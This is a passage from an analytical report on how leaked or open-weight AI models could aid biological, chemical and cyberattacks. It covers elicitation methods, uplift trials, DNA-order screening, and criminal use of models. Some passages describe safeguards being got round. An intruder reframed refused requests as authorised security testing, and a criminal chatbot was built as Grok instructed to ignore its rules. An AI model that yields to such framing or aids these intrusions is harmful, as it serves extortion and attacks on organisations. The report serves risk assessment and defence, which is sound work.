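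*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open-weight model on a protected model's harmless outputs closed about 40 per cent of the gap between the open-weight model and an unrestricted leading model on harmful chemistry tasks. Someone with the leading model's weights would still have had a clear advantage on those tasks.

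That advantage might not last long. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, so a public model could match a newly leaked one within about half a year. So a current model's weights are probably worth more than a method at first, but a method that keeps working on new models could be worth more over several years.

### The dispute over publishing methods

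Shevlane and colleagues advise evaluators to be careful about sharing elicitation techniques, especially ones that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, takes a similar view. It says that a company or country may want to warn others when a new system could help criminals anywhere in the world, but that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities, as opposed to just testing them, "could be sensitive to share".

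Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, weigh the risks of cooperation between states such as the United States and China. They think joint work on evaluation is unlikely to improve the world's best models directly. But one state could apply another's elicitation technique to its own models, and a good test could help an effort to build a dangerous capability by showing whether it was succeeding. They consider evaluation a harder area for cooperation than agreed safety procedures or ways to verify claims about AI systems, though they don't advise states to avoid it. Rivals could still share general software for running tests.

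Bucknall and colleagues mainly worry that cooperation will help one state gain on another, which makes little difference to a criminal gang. Cooperation affects gangs indirectly, because each additional organisation that learns a method could leak it.

The first objection to secrecy is that nobody can check a test without knowing how the evaluators ran it. Petrov and Volkov's team more than doubled GPT-4o's early scores on hacking exercises. A reader who saw only the early scores couldn't have told whether the model was weak or the testers hadn't tried hard enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks evaluators to document their elicitation procedure, and its passage on dangerous capabilities leaves out the earlier edition's warning about sharing methods. Evaluators can reconcile documentation with secrecy by reporting how much effort they made and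 what kinds of technique they used, without publishing the prompts or data.

A developer might withhold details because they are dangerous, or because they would show that its tests were poor. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for hazardous information could become "a cover for selective opacity". It proposes that a committee review each decision to withhold something, with members including the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. The researchers would also disclose that they had withheld something and give the basic reason. This would make it harder to hide a weak test, although the lead researcher would still help to judge their own case. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that developers shouldn't remove findings from outside evaluators' reports merely because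 they are unfavourable.

Developers could instead share methods privately with outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out how much they might disclose. A developer that put security first might reveal only the model's standing instructions and which tools, permissions and scaffolds it has. One that put accurate tests first, or could control the risk of a leak, might also explain how the scaffolds work. An evaluator without that explanation may build a worse scaffold and underestimate the model's capabilities.

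Another objection to secrecy is that it leaves defenders unprepared. Software companies deciding how quickly to fix flaws and developers about to publish a model's weights both need to know what an attacker could do with a free model and good elicitation methods. If only a few laboratories know the best methods, everyone else will tend to underestimate the danger, and criminals may still find the same methods on their own.

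How much publication helps criminals depends on how soon they would have found the method anyway. Publishing a method that a competent programmer would think of in a week saves them a week, but secrecy could delay them for much longer if the method took a team of experts a year. The case for publishing also depends on what defenders can do with the information. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A software company can also run a new hacking method against its own products and fix the flaws it finds. A method that draws out dangerous biological knowledge has no equally quick fix, so the case for publishing methods in full is much stronger for hacking than for biology.

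### What OpenAI and AISI share

OpenAI had to decide how much to disclose when it published its study of malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues reported the test results in detail and named the public datasets they had used, but described their internal datasets only briefly. They described the training only in general terms and did not release the fine-tuned models' weights. They argued that such a general account would help attackers little, and that openness about the process was worth the remaining risk.

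OpenAI was sensible to describe its method in general terms and withhold the weights. Other researchers had already published ways to remove refusals, and people could already download models that didn't refuse, so the description revealed little. The weights would have been much more useful to an attacker because they were the product of OpenAI's own training software and expertise. However, outsiders can't repeat the experiment exactly and have to trust OpenAI's account of how hard it tried, but the paper includes enough detail for readers to see some of its limits.

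Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also shares general tools and guidance but has been more careful with sensitive test material. It offers a checklist of good elicitation practice, has published Inspect, its general software for running tests, and has called for common tools, shared norms and places where researchers can exchange methods responsibly. When it published its first results in May 2024, it reported how models had done on more than 600 chemistry and biology questions but kept the questions private and identified the five models only by colour. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, now name the open-weight models they assess.

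Publishing only a high-level description of a method may protect it less as AI improves, because a coding agent could fill in the missing details. AISI has tested a related problem, whether agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, a developer that publishes a paper about a tool but restricts access to the tool has less control over who gets it.

### Whether leaked methods have caused harm

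Attackers have used elicitation methods to do harm. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in a largely automated hacking campaign. The group had built its own scaffold rather than using one leaked from a developer or an evaluator. Shevlane and colleagues, Bucknall and colleagues, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describe the misuse of shared techniques as a possibility, and cite no actual case when they make this argument.

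Misuse of a leaked elicitation method would be hard to recognise. Investigators who find a copy of stolen weights can compare it with the original. If they find a good prompt on a criminal's computer, they may not be able to tell from the prompt itself whether it came from a leak, a published paper or an afternoon of trial and error.

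## Biological and chemical weapons

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards against helping people make weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies' tests had neither shown nor ruled out that the models could give novices meaningful help. The safeguards included filters on questions and answers, which anyone running a copy of the weights can leave out. How dangerous such a copy would be depends largely on how much of the difficulty of making a weapon is knowing what to do.

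### The stages of an attack

A biological or chemical attack has four broad stages.

| Stage | Where a model could help | What else decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Finding and explaining published research; pointing out gaps in a plan | Judging which information to trust |
| Acquisition | Explaining what a project needs | Money, legal controls, suppliers' checks, access to a laboratory |
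| Production | Interpreting results; suggesting why an experiment failed | Practised technique, equipment, time, avoiding accidents |
| Release | General planning | Condition of the agent, weather, secrecy, luck |

An attack fails if any stage fails. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 50 per cent chance of making a sound plan, then a 20 per cent chance of getting the materials, a 5 per cent chance of producing the weapon and a 20 per cent chance of releasing it effectively. The overall chance of success is 1 in 1,000. A model that made good planning certain would only double that chance, because planning was already the easiest stage. A model that raised the chance of producing the weapon from 5 to 20 per cent would quadruple it. How much a model adds to the risk therefore depends heavily on whether its help carries over into the laboratory.

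### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that attacked the Tokyo underground, had more money and better-trained people than almost any other non-state group that has tried to make biological or chemical weapons. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and by some estimates its assets were as high as $1 billion. Its leading chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had been a graduate student in virology at Kyoto University. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and his colleagues interviewed some of the sect's imprisoned members and published a history of its chemical and biological programmes in 2011.

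Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme came before its chemical one and killed nobody. The sect began trying to produce botulinum toxin in 1990, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria over a Tokyo neighbourhood. Genetic tests later showed that the bacteria were an animal vaccine strain that doesn't cause the disease. Danzig and his colleagues could not establish which of several possible mistakes had ruined the botulinum work.

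The sect did kill people with its chemical weapons, releasing sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, which killed eight, and in Tokyo in March 1995, which killed at least 13 and sent thousands to hospital. The chemical programme still fell far short of its plans. The sect built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but the factory had repeated accidents and never worked as intended. Members made the sarin for the Tokyo attack in a hurry because they expected a police raid. The sarin was impure and they released it crudely, which limited the deaths.

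The difference was partly due to training. Tsuchiya's suited his task, whereas Endo had studied a different branch of biology from the one he needed. The materials also mattered. A chemist can test whether a reaction has produced the right substance and doesn't have to keep it alive. Endo's team had to obtain the right organism and keep it both alive and dangerous, and apparently did not realise how badly it was failing.

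A capable model might have caught some of the biological mistakes, since several came from a lack of knowledge. It would have helped less with the factory's accidents, or with the rigid hierarchy that, in Danzig's account, distorted the sect's judgement of its own work. The case shows that money, degrees and years of effort don't guarantee success, but a single case can't show how often lack of knowledge is the obstacle.

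A trained person with access to a pathogen may need little help to carry out an attack. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, sent the letters that killed five Americans in 2001, apparently on his own. A scientific review later questioned how firmly the genetic evidence tied the anthrax to a flask he kept. Ivins had decades of experience and worked with the bacteria legally, so he would have needed little help from a model.

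### Trials on written and computer-based tasks

The first uplift trials found little effect. In a study by OpenAI with 100 participants, those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers about creating biological threats than those with only the internet, but the difference could have been due to chance. RAND had teams plan attacks with and without a model and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Both studies, reviewed in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), used models that are long out of date.

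The more recent *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect when it tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. (This is not the Zhang who devised the attacker profiles described earlier.) The team came mainly from Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, with models for some tasks and without them for others. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each, with or without models. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

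Novices with models got over 17 per cent of the answers right, compared with about 5 per cent for those with only the internet. This is a gain of roughly 12 percentage points, and makes them about three and a half times as accurate. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is an odds ratio. At 5 per cent, the odds of a correct answer are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives about 4 to 19, or 18 per cent.

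The gains were larger on some of the tests closest to dangerous work. On practical questions about human pathogens, novices scored 41 per cent with models and 10 per cent without, while experts without models scored 31 per cent. On a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, novices scored 28 per cent with models and 5 per cent without, while experts without models scored 22 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so these results don't show that a novice with a chatbot can replace a virologist.

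Models gave no advantage on a long virology design exercise, where people scored 53 per cent with them and 58 per cent without. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper the exercise was based on, and they suspect that this removed the hardest part, finding the right source. If so, models help most when people don't yet know what to read. The result is not very reliable, because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help.

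On most of the tests, the best model alone beat novices using models. In molecular biology, for example, models alone scored 49 per cent, while novices with models scored 25 per cent. The participants could have got more out of the models, so novices may gain more as people learn when to rely on a model's answers.

About 90 per cent of the participants with models gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely reduced misuse, which is more than the evidence shows, because many of the questions concerned ordinary laboratory methods that a model has no strong reason to refuse. Still, since the safeguards apparently did little to hold participants back, the results give a reasonable idea of how much a copy without safeguards would help with this sort of task.

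### The laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined whether such gains would carry over to practical work. Their organisation, Active Site, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Four in five were undergraduates, and half were from biological fields.

The trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA and trying to produce a harmless virus. The researchers told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the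 leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Only 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent compared with 55 per cent). They also generally got further, with a higher proportion completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

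So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks. They calculated afterwards that, with so few successes, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial. It estimated that AI models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. This range is consistent with no benefit or a fairly large one, but makes a fourfold gain unlikely for the models and users in this trial.

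The models ran without their safety classifiers, as a stolen copy would. The trial was easier than real weapon-making because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to work in secret or combine the tasks into one project. But unlike a determined attacker, participants could not study outside the sessions and had to stop after eight weeks.

### Why the two results differ

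The obvious explanation is that laboratory work takes tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which supports this explanation. It is easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it than by reading a description.

Bad advice from the models was also to blame. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' chat records and notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants made some choices on a computer before starting the practical work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having made the right choice. But many of those 56 had requested several options, and some later used the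 wrong ones. Only 29 went into their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

Counting only participants who started with a workable plan raises the success rate for the practical work from 12 out of 56 (21 per cent) to 12 out of 29 (41 per cent). If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded. The true number would probably be lower, because people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If so, repeating the trial today could find more uplift even if the participants were no better at laboratory work.

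*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that people lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. It estimates that someone can learn basic manual techniques within weeks without a teacher, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. It notes that American universities award more than 130,000 biological and biomedical science degrees a year, and argues that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills.

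The laboratory trial supports them on the basic skills, since more than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells. It gives less support to the idea that basic skills are enough. Over 90 per cent of both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even in a laboratory equipped for them, and Aum's scientists failed with far more time and money. But the low success rate is no reason to dismiss the danger. Five people with no AI and almost no experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so a model would be adding to what some novices can already do.

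### A trial with open-weight models

In November 2026, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a small trial with two newer open-weight models. Reflection, an American developer, tested whether its model Beam would help novices more than Moonshot's Kimi K3, which people could already download. Twenty people without scientific training, ten using each model, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus from a past pandemic. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work.

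Nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi K3 scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group that used only the internet. It does suggest that Beam adds little for novices who could already use Kimi K3, although 20 people is a very small sample. The person who scored 56 may also matter more than the averages to someone planning for a leak, since thousands of people may try the model and one success could be a disaster. One high scorer in ten is consistent with a true proportion anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

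| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Reflection AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 | 20 |
| Work | Questions and computer tasks | Practical laboratory tasks | A written plan |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions | 5 hours |
| Comparison | Models or internet only | Models or internet only | Beam or Kimi K3 |
| Main result | About 5% correct without models, over 17% with them | 6.6% finished the core tasks without models, 5.2% with them | Median score of zero in both groups |

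Reflection AI also gave Beam and 12 other open-weight models SecureBio's test on human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48 and 61 per cent, well above SecureBio's reference score for experts of 31 per cent. In the Scale AI study, the closed models of mid-2025 averaged 41 per cent on the same test on their own, though the questions may have changed. The models that anyone can now download are therefore probably better at answering questions on this subject than the closed models in the two larger trials were.

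Many of them also refuse few dangerous requests. In another of SecureBio's tests, Reflection gave the 13 models 398 high-risk biology requests that they should refuse. The best refused 77 per cent, Beam 65 per cent and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 61 per cent, but none of the other ten refused more than 36 per cent. Some of the answers may have been wrong or useless, since the test counted any real attempt as an answer. Still, a user of those ten models would often get an answer without removing any safeguards.

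### People who already have some training

The trials tested novices, but Chan and colleagues think that people with some university training in biology may gain more. Such people can ask more precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong. Experts in a neighbouring field could use a model to fill gaps in their knowledge, as Endo might have done, while experts in the field itself would mainly save time. A group can also turn advice into results more easily than a lone attacker because its members can divide the work and pool their skills.

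Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, the report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could have helped with biological weapons, and Anthropic banned accounts in response. Such research often has peaceful uses too, so the cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon.

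These five cases don't show that novices pose no threat, since a novice's clumsy questions may be easier for a hosted model to refuse and less likely to end up in a report. Anthropic could see the cases only because the researchers were using its servers.

### Chemical weapons

All the trials described so far concern biology. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical weapons, although these have killed more people in terrorist attacks than biological weapons have. When Reflection gave its 13 models a standard set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, they answered between 59 and 78 per cent correctly, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The questions leave out the most sensitive material and do not test whether a model can guide a person through practical work.

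A model might give less uplift in chemistry than in biology because the basic science is older and easier to find, and Aum made chemical weapons without AI. But Aum's experience suggests that its chemists were closer to causing mass casualties than its biologists, so a little help might have made more difference to the chemists. Nobody has published a chemistry trial on the scale of Active Site's that could settle this.

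In an experiment published in 2022, researchers used a model designed to find new medicines to propose toxic molecules instead, and it listed tens of thousands within hours. This caused alarm, but a longer list of possible poisons does little for a group that can't make the well-known ones, and Aum's problems were with production and release.

Aum also bought its chemicals before the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, came into force in 1997. The treaty requires members to monitor trade in many of the ingredients, so a similar group would now find it harder to buy large quantities without attracting attention. Those controls work the same way whether or not the buyer has used AI.

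### Specialised biology models

Genome models, like the protein models described earlier, work with biological data instead of ordinary language. They learn from DNA sequences and can predict the effects of a mutation or write new sequences. Evo 2, one of the largest, was trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters, and anyone can download its weights.

Researchers have used the AI models Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These were the first whole working genomes designed by AI, but an expert team had to choose the starting point, build the designs and find the few that worked. Chan and colleagues report that no published study has used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown in a laboratory that it works.

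Genome models mainly help experts because their output consists of sequences and scores. Unlike a chatbot, they can't explain to a beginner what a word means or why an experiment went wrong, and a beginner would not know which of their suggestions to trust. A sequence that looks new isn't necessarily dangerous, since a pathogen needs several properties at once to cause an epidemic. But an expert who can build and test designs could use such a model to search far more possibilities than before.

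The division between chatbots and specialised biology models is becoming less clear. Developers have connected chatbots to biology software, so a user can describe a goal in plain words and have an agent operate the tools. One such system, CRISPR-GPT, helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Agents can also write instructions for laboratory robots, which could one day reduce the need for hands-on laboratory skill. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much such systems help untrained people.

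One survey found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and examined 57 of the best in detail. It rated 13 of those 57 as having high potential for misuse, and 8 of the 13 were fully open. A separate survey of 375 tools found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

Refusals can't prevent misuse of a model that processes only DNA, because the model can't distinguish a vaccine researcher from a terrorist. Developers can exclude data on dangerous viruses from training, but others can restore much of that knowledge, as Maiwald and colleagues did with protein models. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that most of the protection must come from controls outside the model.

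### Screening of DNA orders

Someone has to turn a design on a computer into a physical molecule before it can infect anyone. Most laboratories do this by ordering DNA from a company that synthesizes it, and many of these companies check both the customer and the order. Software compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones. If it finds a match, staff ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for, and they can refuse the order.

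Screening of DNA orders works the same way whether the customer used a hosted model, a stolen copy, a genome model or a textbook, so a DNA company can still refuse an order after a developer has lost control of its weights. Screening can also improve after a leak. When researchers at Microsoft found in 2023 that screening software was missing some AI-designed sequences, they told the software makers privately. Updates had substantially improved detection by the time the researchers published their findings in 2025.

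Screening of DNA orders is incomplete. The main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, requires its members to screen orders, and they are commonly estimated to hold about 80 per cent of the market. Companies outside the group may screen less carefully or not at all. Companies that screen also differ in which sequences they treat as dangerous. Some laboratories now have benchtop machines that make DNA on site, and Chan and colleagues want manufacturers to build screening and user checks into them.

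Screening costs money and delays orders, so a careful company may lose customers to a careless one unless the law requires both to screen. In 2024 the US government published a framework that required scientists with federal grants to buy only from companies that screened, but it placed no general duty on companies or on privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's account of the five Claude cases published that September, still described gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research.

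Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require checks on sales of the most worrying synthetic DNA. International coverage matters because a buyer refused in one country may be able to order from another.

Confidentiality concerns have also slowed adoption. Customers don't want to reveal valuable designs, and publishing a full list of dangerous sequences would itself be risky. A system called SecureDNA uses encryption to compare an order with the list without revealing either. Chan and colleagues also recommend common definitions of dangerous sequences and ways for companies to share records of suspicious orders, since each company sees only its own customers.

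Screening doesn't stop someone who already has access to a dangerous organism, as Ivins did. It is most useful against people who have a design but no laboratory source for the material, who are also the people a copied model might help most.

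## Cyberattacks and extortion

An intruder can carry out almost all of a cyberattack from a computer, whereas a biological attacker also needs materials and a laboratory. A model can therefore help at every stage of a cyberattack, and an agent can carry out some stages itself. Criminals already use models this way, though nearly all the well-documented cases involve hosted models.

### The stages of an intrusion

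Most criminals who break into companies want money. They lock the victim's files with ransomware, threaten to publish stolen data, or do both.

| Stage | What the intruder does | Where a model saves time | Where it can replace skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Looks for organisations that run vulnerable software | Sorting thousands of search results | Little skill needed |
| Getting in | Uses a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceptive email | Writing messages; adapting existing attack code | Finding new flaws and writing code to exploit them |
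| Taking control | Explores the network and gains an administrator's powers | Repeating routine steps on many machines | Making sense of unfamiliar systems |
| Stealing data | Copies the files that would do most damage if published | Reading and sorting documents | Understanding records in a foreign language or specialist field |
| Extortion | Demands payment and negotiates | Drafting demands | Estimating what the victim can afford |

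An established gang mainly saves labour. If an intrusion takes one person 40 hours and an agent cuts that to 5 hours of supervision, the same person can attack eight times as many organisations. A novice can attempt stages of an intrusion that would otherwise be too difficult.

### Cases with hosted models

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming assistant, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used Claude to look for vulnerable systems, help with the break-ins, sort the stolen files and suggest how much to demand from each victim. An operation like this would normally take a team. Instead of locking the data, the criminal threatened to publish it, and some demands exceeded $500,000.

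The same report described another criminal who seemed unable to write the harder parts of their ransomware without Claude. The seller charged $400 to $1,200 for it, and buyers needed even less skill than the seller did.

The most detailed criminal case from 2026 became known because the intruders left one of their servers exposed. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes what the security company SOCRadar found on it. The intruders were affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen, which means they carried out attacks with the groups' software. They targeted an estimated 62 organisations. A person wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, while an agent did the work using commercial models. The agent reached these models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests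 to many models.

The server held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions, or about 62 a session. When a model refused, the operator often presented the request as authorised security testing instead of switching to another model. The safeguards therefore made the intruders do some extra work but didn't stop them.

The intruders used familiar methods. They got in through flaws in internet-facing equipment such as remote-access systems, and after that, reused passwords helped them most. At one victim, a single password opened the remote-access system, servers, backups and security software. The intruders' own records show mixed results against the security products that large companies use. Ordinary precautions would have blocked or slowed much of this campaign, even though an agent carried it out.

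Criminals may also have begun to use models to find or exploit zero-days, flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. In May 2026 Google's investigators found that criminals had prepared an attack on such a flaw and planned to use it on many victims at once. According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of a language model. Google doesn't believe the criminals used its Gemini models. The code doesn't show whether they used a hosted model or a local one.

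### What local weights add

The provider of a hosted model can close a criminal's account and keep records of each request, which may help identify and warn victims and serve as evidence in court. A criminal who runs a model locally has no such account. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that it is hard to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model because its user can prevent the activity from being recorded. Without those records, investigators have to rely on the traces the intruder leaves behind.

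Local weights also allow unlimited retries, which are especially useful in hacking because, as explained earlier, success is easy to recognise.

Local weights also let criminals build a model into malware. Researchers at New York University built a prototype, PromptLock, to test the idea. The security company ESET discovered it in August 2025 and, not knowing its origin, called it the first known AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller version of the OpenAI model described earlier, to write new scripts on each infected machine. Because the scripts varied, antivirus software that looks for known code would have less to match. The researchers estimated that a complete attack used about 23,000 tokens, which would have cost around 70 cents on a hosted model and nothing in fees on a local one.

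Attackers face practical obstacles to putting the model on a victim's machine. The weights of gpt-oss-20b take up about 13 gigabytes, and an ordinary office computer would run the model slowly, if at all. The malware can instead connect to a model on the attacker's server, but defenders can then look for the connection and block it.

Attackers who use an open-weight model do not always run it on their own hardware. In July 2025 Ukrainian officials reported malware that used Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, to generate commands during an attack, and they linked the malware to a Russian state group. The malware reached Qwen through a service hosted by Hugging Face, which could have cut off its access.

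### Criminal chatbots

Sellers have offered chatbots for criminals since at least 2023, when one called WormGPT appeared. Its seller said it was built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products sold under the same name. It found that one was xAI's hosted model Grok with instructions to ignore its rules, and that the other used Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. Casper and colleagues cite this research as evidence that people have fine-tuned open-weight models specifically for malicious tasks.

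Sellers' descriptions of these products are unreliable. De Gregorio describes Xanthorox, which appeared on criminal forums in early 2025, as a model built for hacking that ran on private infrastructure. Google's investigators reported in February 2026 that it relied on commercial products, including Gemini. Buyers who believed their use was private may therefore have been sending requests to Google.

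### How strong the evidence of local use is

The strongest 2026 evidence that intruders used open-weight models comes from a campaign against firewalls in October. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes tools that the security company recovered from the attacker, including an AI hacking platform set up to use the open-weight models DeepSeek and Kimi. Claude Code was also installed. The style of about 40 scripts suggested that AI had helped write them, but Dream had no direct evidence of this.

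Dream's report is weak evidence that criminals run their own models. Dream doesn't report whether the attacker ran DeepSeek and Kimi locally or paid for a hosted version. It also suspects a Chinese actor, who may have been working for a state.

Known cases probably understate how often criminals run models locally, because developers such as Anthropic can report only what happens on their own servers. But SOCRadar and Dream found the intruders' equipment, where they could also have found a local model, and SOCRadar's discovery pointed to hosted models. Many criminals currently seem to get what they need from hosted models. More could run models locally if hosted safeguards improve or open-weight models close the remaining gap in quality.

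### The gap between leading and open-weight models

AISI has run many models through "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack described earlier. The table compares results from different months of 2026.

| Model | Weights | Average number of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Closed | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Closed | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Open | 17 |
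| Best American models in the comparison with Kimi K3 | Closed | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 did slightly better in July than the closed model Opus 4.6 had done in February. This delay of about five months fits AISI's separate estimate of 4 to 7 months. The delay matters more in a long attack than in a short exercise, because an intruder who stops halfway may have nothing to sell or hold to ransom. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 on par with Opus 4.6 in hacking overall, but on AISI's cyber range it stopped five steps earlier than Opus 4.6 on average.

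The best models now complete nearly the whole cyber range, so their scores on it will soon be too close to tell them apart. The range also has no defenders, so these scores are a poor guide to how any of the models would do against a well-defended company.

### If Claude Mythos Preview had leaked

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it to a few dozen organisations that make or defend important software. The company said the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, Anthropic asked its models to turn known flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic employees with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a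 working attack by morning.

AISI's tests supported the claim that Mythos Preview was a large advance. The model solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises and was the first to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

A leak of the weights that month would have been especially dangerous because software makers had fixed less than 1 per cent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anyone with the weights could have searched the same programs and found many of the same flaws. The contractors who used the model without permission had only hosted access, which Anthropic could end. A thief would still have needed expensive hardware. Extortion also requires choosing victims and collecting the money, which ransomware gangs already know how to do, so they would probably have gained more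 than novices.

AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding software flaws, argued that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than it looked. It gave small, cheap models, some of them open-weight, the pieces of code containing several of the best-known flaws Anthropic had found, and many of the models recognised them. This shows that small models can understand such flaws when pointed to the right code, but not that they could have found that code among millions of lines or written the attacks. A leak would have added those two abilities.

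The extra danger would also have faded as open-weight models caught up. If they stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would have reached roughly Mythos Preview's April level between August and November 2026. By then defenders would have had time to fix many of the flaws, though owners of old equipment might not have installed the fixes.

### PHP2Shell

AI models have made software flaws cheap to find, so defenders have to patch them quickly, before attackers exploit them. In July 2026 researchers used a hosted OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, to find a flaw that let outsiders take over WordPress sites without logging in. The search took about ten hours and $25 of computing. Attackers were exploiting the flaw less than two days after the fix came out, and the INC and Gentlemen affiliates developed their own attack on it.

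In October the same race took place on a larger scale, over two flaws in PHP. This programming language runs on the servers of about 70 per cent of websites, according to one of the reports collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found the flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, which could let an outsider run commands on a server without a password. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had learned of the problem two years earlier. AI therefore wasn't needed to notice the problem, but the new findings turned it into an emergency.

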